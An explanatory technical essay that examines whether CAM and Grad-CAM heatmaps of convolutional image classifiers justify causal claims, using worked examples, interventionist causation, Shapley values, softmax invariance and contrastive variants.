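# Can saliency-map explanations of convolutional networks support causal claims?

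## How CAM and Grad-CAM make a heatmap, and what is in dispute

Class Activation Mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining the output of convolutional neural networks that classify images. Given a photograph, a trained network and a class such as "tiger cat", each method produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that is enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it in colour. The warmest colours mark the parts that score highest for the class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks of one particular design. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to almost any convolutional network, with no need to rebuild or retrain the network.

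Such heatmaps are now routine. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 papers that generate, refine or analyse them, and excludes the many papers that only apply them. They are common in medical imaging. The scoping review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found CAM or Grad-CAM variants in 21 of its 32 studies, and in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 recorded uses of an explanation method. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, the maps are usually meant to highlight "image regions that influence the networks' decisions", so that radiologists can compare those regions with their own reasoning. The word "influence" makes this a causal claim, and whether a heatmap justifies it depends on how the network computes its answer and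 which part of that computation the map records.

### From a photograph to a class score

A convolutional network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and passes it through a series of layers. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. A filter that covers 3×3 pixels of a colour image has 27 weights because it spans all three colours (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The network slides each filter across the grid, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. It then usually applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

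The results, one for each position, form a grid called the filter's feature map. A large number means that the image patch at that position fits the pattern in the weights. Because the filter applies the same weights at every position, a pattern that moves two pixels to the right in the photograph also moves two places to the right in the feature map. The map therefore records both where the pattern occurred and how strongly.

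The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps from the previous layer. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 window. Designers often halve the maps' height and width at each pooling step and then double the number of filters, so the deep layers hold many small maps. After training, filters in the first layer often detect edges and blobs. Filters in later layers respond to increasingly complex combinations of these, over a larger area of the photograph.

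The last convolutional layer is the final layer whose output still has a spatial layout. In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, this output consists of 512 feature maps, each a 14×14 grid of numbers. A cell is one position in that grid across all 512 maps, so it is a list of 512 numbers. The head is everything between this layer and the class scores. In VGG-16, it is a stack of fully connected layers, which lose the spatial layout because each unit computes a weighted sum of every number in the layer before it.

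Zhou and colleagues worked with a much simpler head. It first replaces each feature map by its mean, a step known as global average pooling. It then multiplies each mean by a weight that belongs to the class in question and adds up the products. The total is the class score. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the number that filter $k$ produces at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links filter $k$ to class $c$, the score is

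$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

A last operation, softmax, turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P^c = \frac{\exp(S^c)}{\sum_{d} \exp(S^{d})}.$$

The probability that softmax gives a class depends on the other classes' scores as well as its own. If a network has only two classes, with scores of 5 and 4, the first class gets a probability of 73%. If the second class's score rises from 4 to 6, the first class's probability drops to 27%, even though its score is still 5. CAM starts from the class score before softmax, as does the standard form of Grad-CAM for classifiers.

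### The CAM formula, on a network with two filters

A last convolutional layer with two filters and a 2×2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that for some image the feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the class has weight 3 for filter 1 and weight −1 for filter 2. Filter 1 counts in favour of the class, filter 2 against it. Global average pooling gives 2 for filter 1 and 1 for filter 2, so the class score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

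Averaging over cells and adding over filters are both sums, and their order makes no difference. CAM rests on that fact. Instead of averaging each feature map and then weighting it, one can weight the filters inside each cell and then average over the cells. The number for each cell is its CAM value:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}.$$

In the example the top-left cell gets 3 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 12 and the top-right cell gets 3 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2. The whole map is

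$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -2 \\ -2 & 12 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its average is 5, the class score. (Zhou and colleagues describe the pooling as an average but write it as a plain sum. On that convention the score would be 20 and the cells would add up to it. The map itself is the same either way. They also set the bias, a constant that many networks add to each score, to zero.)

Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph turns it into a heatmap. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14×14 grid spreads over a patch about 16 pixels wide, so these heatmaps look like soft blobs rather than outlines.

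CAM needs the simple head, which most networks of the time did not have. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the fully connected layers out of three well-known networks, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters and a pooling step, and trained the result further on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for this task. In most cases classification got worse by one or two percentage points, but the networks could now locate objects. To do this, they kept the part of each map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece, which they checked against human annotations. With some tuning of how the boxes were chosen, their best network, trained without boxes, had an error rate of 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with them. This is an impressive result about where the maps fall, but weaker evidence about what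 the network used, since a map can land on the right object while the score depends partly on something else in the picture.

### Grad-CAM

A head with several layers offers no single weight that ties a feature map to a class. Grad-CAM puts a gradient in its place. The gradient of the class score with respect to one number in a feature map is the rate at which the score changes when that number rises very slightly and all the others in the layer stay put. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers these gradients for every cell and filter in a single backward pass. Grad-CAM averages them over the cells to get one weight per filter, forms the same weighted sum as CAM, and then cuts off negative values:

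$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\!\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight $\alpha^c_k$ as a "partial linearization" of the head, meaning that the method treats the head as a weighted sum near this one image.

For the two-filter network the head really is a weighted sum. Raising one number in the map of filter 1 by 1 raises the mean by a quarter and the class score by three quarters, at whichever of the four cells it happens. So $\alpha_1$ = 0.75, and by the same reasoning $\alpha_2$ = −0.25. The weighted sum and the finished Grad-CAM map are

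$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the cut, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by four. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor, so with this kind of head, Grad-CAM differs from CAM only in the cut.

Because of the rescaling, the colours show how the cells compare with one another for one class, but not how high the class scored. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave the class "airliner" a probability of 0.9999 and the dog's class, "boxer", about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which is fair for a tool that finds objects, but it also means that a class can have a vivid heatmap when the network gives it almost no probability.

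The justification for the cut at zero is also partly conceptual and partly empirical. Selvaraju and colleagues want only the features with a positive influence on the class, and they expect negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. They also report that without the cut, the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class and locate it less well. In the example, the cut deletes the two cells where filter 2 counted against the class, which makes the map cleaner but hides the evidence against the class.

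Grad-CAM works on more kinds of networks than CAM. It runs on an unmodified VGG-16, which had a top-1 classification error of 30.38%, compared with 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM. Its bounding boxes were about as accurate as CAM's, with a localisation error of 56.51% against 57.20%. Grad-CAM also works for networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

Both methods use the last convolutional layer. CAM must use it because the class weights attach only to that layer's feature maps. Grad-CAM could use any convolutional layer, since gradients exist for all of them. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last as the best compromise because it keeps the spatial layout that fully connected layers destroy and its filters, they say, respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects. In a later version of the paper, they report that the maps get steadily worse at earlier layers,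 where each filter covers less of the image and responds to less meaningful detail.

### What is in dispute

The dispute is over what readers can conclude from the heatmap, not how it is computed. Selvaraju and colleagues present the map as "highlighting the important regions in the image for predicting the concept", which leaves open what "important" means. Elsewhere their wording is plainly causal. They write that a high positive weight for a filter indicates that the presence of the concept it detects "leads to an increase in the class score". They also propose a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

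Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, take the opposite view. They write that saliency maps such as CAM and Grad-CAM "only establish a correlation" and cannot show what would happen if part of the image were masked out. Yet in the same sentence they grant that a map can identify the region "responsible" for a correct classification, so the sceptics' vocabulary is no more settled. Eshghi and colleagues include both readings in one review, describing a heatmap as a view of "where the model looked" but saying that gradients measure "local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that interpretability research often reports mere associations in the language of interventions, so this loose usage may extend well beyond heatmaps.

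The claim that a heatmap shows a cause is disputed partly because it leaves open what kind of thing the cause is. *SUNY* (2023), a method for making causal saliency maps, can treat either a region of the image or a filter as the cause. In *CausAdv*, Debbi (2024) treats the filters of the last convolutional layer as the actual causes of a classification.

A case from the later version of the Grad-CAM paper shows how many readings one picture can bear. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search engine. It did well on similar photographs and poorly on a test set with a balance of men and women. The heatmaps lay over faces and hairstyles. The search results, it turned out, were lopsided: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors and trained the network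 again, it did better on the balanced test. Someone who sees the original heatmap for "nurse", red over a woman's hair, might conclude any of four things:

1. This cell was a cause. The activity at one position of the last convolutional layer, the one drawn over the hair, raised the score for "nurse".
2. This region of the image was a cause. With the hair painted over, the score would have been lower.
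3. This filter, or the feature it detects, was a cause. Some filter that responds to long hair, say, raised the score, wherever in the photograph the hair happened to be.
4. This thing in the world was a cause. The skewed search results taught the network to rely on hair. Or, for a red patch on a medical scan, the tissue under the patch is what makes the patient ill.

These claims are about different objects. In the two-filter network, the top-left cell contains the numbers 4 and 0, one from each filter, while filter 1 produces a grid of four numbers, one for each cell. The CAM formula sums over filters, so the finished map has a value for each cell but none for individual filters. A patch of pixels is a third kind of object, and all three are inside the computer, unlike the patient.

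In practice, too, a Grad-CAM map can reveal a shortcut the network has learned without showing what caused its answer on a particular picture. Birchfield trained a small network on photographs of cats and cars after adding a white 5×5 square to the top-left corner of every car picture. The network learned to rely on the square, and was right on 98% of test pictures with it and 63% without it. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square's area on every marked picture and on 92% of clean ones. For a network trained without the squares, the peak never fell there, even on marked pictures. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because the map exposed the shortcut even when the square was missing, which is useful to someone auditing the network. But a reader who took one of the clean-picture heatmaps to mean that a white square had caused the answer would be wrong, because the picture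 had no square.

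## What a causal claim about a network's output says

Interventionism is the view that a cause is something one could change in order to change the outcome, so a white square cannot have caused a network's answer on a picture that has no white square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses two versions of this view, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, applies Woodward's version to neural networks. On Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), sets the variable X to a chosen value x and lets the rest of the system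 run as before.

The causal relation runs one way. In the network that distinguished doctors from nurses, overwriting a feature map can change the score for "nurse", but overwriting the score doesn't change any feature map. Nobody can test the claim "the hair caused the answer" without specifying which variable to change, what value to give it and which output to measure.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to research on the insides of neural networks, chiefly language models. For a filter that responds to long hair, the rungs look like this:

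- **Association.** Over many photographs, does high activity in the filter go with a high score for "nurse"?
- **Intervention.** Does the score change, on average, when someone sets the filter's feature map to zero?
- **Counterfactual.** On this one photograph, would the score have been lower if the feature map had been zero?

Joshi and colleagues adopt Pearl's rule that evidence from one rung of his causal ladder does not justify a claim on the next. In the doctor-and-nurse photographs, for example, most of the nurses were women, so a long-hair filter would tend to be active when the "nurse" score was high, even if the head gave that filter no weight and relied entirely on uniforms.

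To see how often researchers break this rule, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally. About half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods supported. This figure is uncertain because the annotators inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe the gaps between claims and methods as potential.

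They also consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to verify for image classifiers, because a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so no hidden chance factor can differ between two runs. Anyone with the network can load the nurse's photograph again, zero the feature map and see what the score would have been. Verification is harder when the supposed cause is the hair itself, because no setting in the network removes the hair without changing anything else.

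### Is a heatmap only a correlation?

Spelled out, the complaint of Narendra and colleagues that saliency maps show only a correlation, and not what masking part of the image would do, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call part of an image or a network a cause is to say what would happen if that part were different.
2. Whoever makes a heatmap runs the network on the image as it is, and changes nothing.
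3. Observing a system without changing it reveals only associations.
4. Therefore a heatmap reveals only associations, and supports no causal claim.

Joshi and colleagues nearly endorse this. In an appendix, they place "feature attribution", the family of methods that includes heatmaps, on the bottom rung, among methods that only compute statistics from forward passes. Millière and Buckner also doubt that attribution methods give evidence strong enough to refute a false hypothesis about a network, and they recommend intervening on the network directly.

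The first premise is just interventionism. The problem is the premise that observation reveals only associations. It holds for someone who has data but does not know the equations that produced them, as is usually the case for a doctor with a table of patient records. Someone who has a trained network has the equations. In the two-filter network of the previous section, the class score was three times the mean of filter 1 minus the mean of filter 2, or 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. Halving the mean of filter 1 would therefore lower the score to 2. This is a conclusion about an intervention, and it requires no experiment.

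A gradient is a conclusion of the same kind. By definition,

$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{S^c(A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon) - S^c(A^k_{ij})}{\varepsilon},$$

where the other numbers in the layer keep their values. The top of the fraction is the effect of an intervention: raise one number by ε and see how far the score moves. Backpropagation obtains the limit from the network's own weights. "Correlation" is the wrong word for this, if only because a correlation needs many cases and Grad-CAM works from a single image.

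The evidence that Millière and Buckner cite against attribution methods does not involve gradients either. It concerns attention scores in language models, which researchers read off a forward pass, and the finding that many of the components that produce those scores can be switched off with little effect. Grad-CAM also does not fit Joshi and colleagues' description of a method that only computes statistics from forward passes, because it needs a backward pass. Another error they list, mistaking "local sensitivity" for a "global causal role", applies better to Grad-CAM.

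By Woodward's definition, a number in the last layer is a direct cause of the class score if the score's gradient with respect to it is not zero, because some small change to the number would change the score. But this condition is easy to meet. In a network with CAM's simple head, every position in a feature map meets it if the filter's weight for the class is not zero, even positions where the filter detected nothing and the map contains a zero.

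So the argument is too broad, but Narendra and colleagues' example still holds. Masking is a large change, and a gradient gives the response to a tiny one. Masking also alters pixels, whereas Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to activations several layers later. Learning the result of a deletion requires either knowing that the network's head has a form for which the gradient reliably predicts that result, or carrying out the deletion. Narendra and colleagues did the latter, zeroing filters at random and fitting a causal model to the results.

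### Gradient, contribution and effect

Suppose a class score depends on a single number x in the last layer, and on some image x is 4 and the score is 10. The table gives three ways a head could compute the score from x. A few ReLU units are enough to build any of them.

| Score as a function of x | Score at x = 4 | Gradient at x = 4 | Gradient × x | Effect of setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
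| 2.5x | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 · min(x, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 · max(0, x − 3) | 10 | 10 | 40 | −10 |

In every row, deleting x reduces the score to zero, but the gradients are 2.5, 0 and 10. With the head 10 · min(x, 1), the score reaches its maximum at x = 1, so a small change around x = 4 has no effect and the gradient is zero. A heatmap that uses this gradient would leave out x, the only thing the score depends on. With 10 · max(0, x − 3), the score rises steeply at x = 4, so the gradient overstates how much the score depends on x.

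The fourth column matters because CAM-type maps multiply gradients by activations (Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over the cells). Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, explains this product as a contribution, meaning one of the terms that add up to the score. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the average rise in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders in which the players can join one at a time. Cai treats the cells of the layer as the players and the network's output as the payoff. With the head replaced by its straight-line approximation at the current image, each cell's Shapley value is its gradients times its activations, summed over the filters.

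The approximation is exact for a head that is a weighted sum. The other two heads in the table each output a score of 10, of which the approximation attributes 0 to x for one head and 40 for the other.

Even an input's exact contribution to a score can differ from the effect of deleting that input. Let the score be 10 · min(x + y, 1), with x and y both equal to 1. Whichever input is added first raises the score from 0 to 10, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 5, and the two values add up to the score of 10. Yet deleting either input alone leaves the score at 10, because the other suffices. It is therefore true both that x contributed 5 to the score and that the score would have been the same without x.

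### Naming the output

So far the output has been the class score, but people who look at a heatmap usually want to know why the network was confident, or why it gave one answer and not another. Class probability and decision both depend on the scores of rival classes, which CAM's formula does not include.

Take the feature maps from the previous section again,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

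with means of 2 and 1, but give the head new weights. The target class has weight 1 for filter 1 and weight 0 for filter 2. Its only rival has weights 1 and −2. The target then scores 2 and the rival 2 − 2 = 0, which gives the target a probability of 0.881.

| Intervention | Target's score | Rival's score | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Remove filter 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.881 |
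| Remove filter 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Filter 2 does nothing except hold the rival down. Removing it lifts the rival to 2, and the network can no longer choose between the classes. Filter 1 raises both classes equally, so removing it costs the target its whole score and leaves the probability where it was. The target's CAM map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which comes entirely from filter 1. As a picture of what raised the target's score, this is exactly right. As a picture of why the network preferred the target, it is exactly wrong, since it highlights the two cells that made no difference to the preference and leaves blank the two that did.

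Few trained filters will have a weight of exactly zero for one class and a large weight for its rival, but less extreme differences should be common wherever two classes share most of their features. The network's decision is a further output. In a two-class network, removing a filter can lower the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.6, a large effect, without changing the decision.

### Same probabilities, different map

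The gap between score and probability goes deeper, because softmax ignores anything that all the scores have in common. Adding the same amount t to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor:

$$\frac{\exp(S^c + t)}{\sum_d \exp(S^d + t)} = \frac{e^t \exp(S^c)}{e^t \sum_d \exp(S^d)} = P^c.$$

The amount t need not be constant. It can depend on the image, as long as it is the same for every class.

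The original two-filter network gave the target class weights of 3 and −1 and a score of 5. If we add a rival class with weights of 1 and 2, it scores 4, and the target's probability is 73%. Subtracting 3 from each class's first weight and −1 from its second changes the target's weights to 0 and 0 and the rival's to −2 and 3. The scores are now 0 and −1, still one apart, so the probability is still 73%. For any image, the subtraction changes both scores by the same amount, so the two networks always give the same probabilities. But the target's CAM map, which had 12 in two of its cells, is now zero everywhere.

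Oh and Noh (2025) state the general result in *Beyond Softmax*. Adding δ to a filter's weight for every class leaves all probabilities unchanged but adds δ times that filter's feature map to every class's map. A suitable δ can therefore brighten or darken a heatmap wherever the filter is active, and can make a filter that counted for a class seem to count against it.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They added to every class score ten times the total activity at the top-left position of the network's last pooling layer. The output probabilities stayed the same, but the Grad-CAM map for a soccer ball moved from the ball to the top-left corner of the photograph, and the maps for a maze and a dog moved to the same corner. When they took gradients of the class probability instead,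 the maps did not move. They point out that someone could tamper with a published network in this way and that users would have trouble noticing, because its output would be identical.

Whether the altered heatmaps are wrong, as Lerma and Lucas describe them, depends on which output they are meant to explain. In the altered network, the score for "soccer ball" depends heavily on the top-left cell, so a map of the causes of that score should highlight it. But the cell has gained no influence on the probability or the answer. In Birchfield's network, which learned to spot cars by a white square, the odd patch on the heatmap revealed something that the classification did depend on.

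How much should this worry someone with an ordinary, untampered network? Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the same observation about gradients with respect to pixels. They then ask why such gradients look so orderly when the training objective would permit almost anything. Their answer is that a classifier implicitly contains a model of what the images of each class look like, and that the gradients are orderly because this model is aligned with the real data. For CAM's simple head, part of the answer is arithmetic. With the usual training loss, the gradient for the weight that links filter k to class c is

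$$(P^c - y^c)\, m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the filter's mean activity and $y^c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the labels, so these gradients cancel when one adds them up over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves a filter's average weight across classes, which starts out near zero if the initial weights are random and centred on zero. In a head like that, a class's CAM map is almost the same as its map minus the average map of all classes.

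So training tends to make an ordinary CAM map a comparison with the average class. This rules out extreme shifts like the one Lerma and Lucas constructed, and with only two classes it would correct the misleading map in the example. With a thousand classes, however, comparing a class with the average reveals little about how it differs from one close rival.

### Maps of a difference

The natural reply is to map what softmax responds to. For two classes c and d, this is the difference between their scores:

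$$M^{c-d}_{ij} = \sum_k \left(w^c_k - w^d_k\right) A^k_{ij}.$$

Anything common to both classes cancels, so no shared shift can alter this map, and its average is the target's lead over the rival. In the network where filter 2 held the rival down, the weights of the difference are 0 and 2, and the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It highlights the two cells that are blank in the target's own map. In the network whose map vanished, the difference map has 8 on one diagonal and −6 on the other, before and after the subtraction.

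*DiffGradCAM* (2025) builds Grad-CAM maps from such differences. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) had earlier applied Grad-CAM to a contrast between two classes to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?" With more than two classes, the user has to choose what to compare a class's score with. The options in *DiffGradCAM* include the average of the other classes' scores and their smooth maximum (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials), which gives the highest score the most weight.

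One can also leave the choice to softmax and take the gradient of the class probability. Cai proves what this does. Write $E_c$ for the Grad-CAM map of the score of class c before the cut at zero. The corresponding map for the class probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P^c \sum_{d \neq c} P^d \left(E_c - E_d\right),$$

a sum of difference maps in which each rival counts in proportion to its probability. Up to a positive factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display, this is also the map one gets from *DiffGradCAM*'s smooth maximum. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a related method and likewise concluded that gradients taken after softmax give a contrastive explanation.

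In one of Cai's example photographs, the score-based Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" in the network ResNet-18 also highlighted a boxer dog, while the probability-based map did not. But when the network is nearly certain, every $P^d$ in the formula is close to zero, and the probability-based map fades. For a photograph of an axolotl, ResNet-18's top probability was within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and the probability-based map failed to highlight the animal. Cai fixes the fading by adding the score map back in, but that reintroduces the dependence on shared shifts. Directly mapping a difference of scores avoids both problems.

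Oh and Noh propose a different repair. They freeze the network, attach a second head that scores each class separately with a yes-or-no output, train only that head, and draw the heatmap from it. To test the maps, they multiplied each one with its image and measured how far the class's score fell. For CAM on ResNet-50 and photographs of cars, the average drop shrank from 48.9% to 3.8%, but for CAM on VGG-16 it grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. Whatever the scores, the original head still classifies the image, so the map displays the weights of a head that did not produce the classification.

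*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measures whether heatmaps distinguish between classes. For each correctly classified image, it compares the brightest 5% of pixels in two maps, one for the class the network ranked first and one for the class it ranked second. It calls a method class-sensitive if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the two sets of pixels typically overlap by half or more. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt.

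Even Grad-CAM's pass on DenseNet is doubtful, because it came from a layer that outputs only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the network's head. When Williamson and colleagues tested the layer that feeds the head directly, Grad-CAM failed there too.

The overlap that Williamson and colleagues regard as a defect in the maps need not be one if the claim is about class scores. A network's two highest-scoring classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the dog's face may well raise both scores. Two nearly identical maps would then be correct about each score but would not help explain why one breed scored higher than the other.

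Their own method, also called CASE, averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the component of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. The resulting maps passed the test on all four networks. Hiding the brightest 5% of pixels in these maps lowered the network's confidence by about as much as doing the same with Grad-CAM maps (0.141 against 0.136 on ResNet, a difference well within chance), so the CASE maps were more sensitive to class, but the pixels they highlighted did not have a clearly larger effect on the network's confidence.

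Removing a shared direction is not the same as subtracting a rival's score, and the small network shows the consequence. With the rival as the only contrast class, the target's weights of 1 and 0 become 0.8 and 0.4, and the map, apart from a constant factor, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The brightest cells in CASE's map are still those of filter 1, whose removal leaves the probability unchanged. Shifting every class's weights by the same amount can also change the map. Subtracting the target's weights from every class, for example, blanks both CASE's map and CAM's. A method can therefore produce different maps for different classes without identifying what made the network choose between them.

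### Negated gradients and the airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues themselves use a term from the top rung. They call the variant with reversed gradients "counterfactual explanations". It highlights cells that count against the class, and removing those cells is supposed to make the network more confident in that class.

With CAM's simple head, this variant recovers the negative values that the cut at zero removed. In the original two-filter network, the top-right cell had a CAM value of −2, and the negated map highlights it. Setting that cell to zero raises the target's score from 5 to 5.5. Whether it also raises confidence depends once more on the rival. Suppose the rival has weights of 3.5 and −3, which again gives it a score of 4 and the target a probability of 73%. The cell was lowering the rival's score by 1.5, so setting it to zero brings both scores to 5.5 and drops the target's probability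 to 50%. The claim about confidence is then false, although the map correctly identifies a cell that lowers the target's score.

The term "counterfactual" also overstates what the procedure does. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense is the result of a specific change to a specific case. The negated map uses the same gradients as the ordinary map and involves no deletion. For heads that are not weighted sums, it has all the faults those gradients have as predictors of a deletion's effect.

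Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with probability 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and that of the cat from 0.2 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the Grad-CAM maps for both still highlighted the right animals.

Softmax turns a difference between scores into a ratio between probabilities, so these probabilities determine the gap between the two scores. The "airliner" score was higher than the "boxer" score by the natural logarithm of 0.9999 / (1.1 × 10⁻²⁰), which is about 46. The probabilities don't determine whether the "boxer" score fell or the "airliner" score rose. The dog's cells may have supported the "boxer" score as strongly as before the alteration, in which case the heatmap was right about that score.

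The saliency map cannot have correctly identified the cause of the network's answer, because the network answered "airliner", not "boxer". An explanation of that answer would have to start from the score for "airliner", or from its lead over the score for "boxer", and account for a change to the pixels that people cannot see.

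## When a heatmap value equals the effect of removing part of the last layer

For one common kind of network, a heatmap value gives the exact change in the class score when the corresponding cell in the last layer's grid is deleted. Deleting a cell means setting its numbers, one for each filter, to zero and running the head again. Whether the heatmap predicts the change depends mainly on whether the head gives every position in the grid the same weight.

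### Average pooling and one linear layer

With a bias $b^c$ included, the class score in CAM's simple head is

$$S^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

Deleting the cell at row p and column q takes one term out of each filter's average and leaves the rest alone. Subtracting the new score from the old one gives

$$S^c - S^c_{\text{without } pq} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{pq} = \frac{M^c_{pq}}{Z}.$$

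The bias cancels, leaving the cell's CAM value divided by the number of cells. This step is exact, so the result holds for a full deletion as well as a tiny change.

Grad-CAM computes the same value from gradients. In this head, the gradient of the score with respect to every value in feature map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$, so the average gradient over the map is the same. The Grad-CAM value is therefore also $M^c_{pq}/Z$ before negative values are set to zero.

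HiResCAM, a method that Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, introduced, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each number in a feature map by that number's own gradient and then adds up over the filters:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}.$$

With the simple head, every gradient in map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$, so HiResCAM also gives $M^c_{pq}/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that CAM and Grad-CAM agree up to a constant, and Draelos and Carin extended the proof to HiResCAM.

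In the two-filter network, the score was 5 and the top-left cell had a CAM value of 12, so deleting that cell should lower the score by 12/4 = 3. The deletion lowers filter 1's mean to 1 and leaves filter 2's mean at 1, so the score becomes 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, as predicted. The same calculation explains why deleting the top-right cell, whose CAM value was −2, raised the score by 0.5 in the previous section.

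The effects of deleting cells also add up. Removing both warm cells lowers the score by 6, from 5 to −1, because no cell in this head can replace another. The previous section's example, in which either of two inputs was enough for the full score, cannot arise here, so a cell's contribution equals the effect of removing it. Accordingly, Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) find in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* that Grad-CAM matches the Shapley values for classifiers with average pooling.

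Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the many networks with this head. The proof applies to the feature maps that the pooling step averages, which in a DenseNet differ from the output of the last convolution. It also applies to the class score, not the class probability. Rescaling the map for display keeps the ratios, so if one cell of a ResNet heatmap has twice the value of another, deleting the first cell lowers the class score twice as much.

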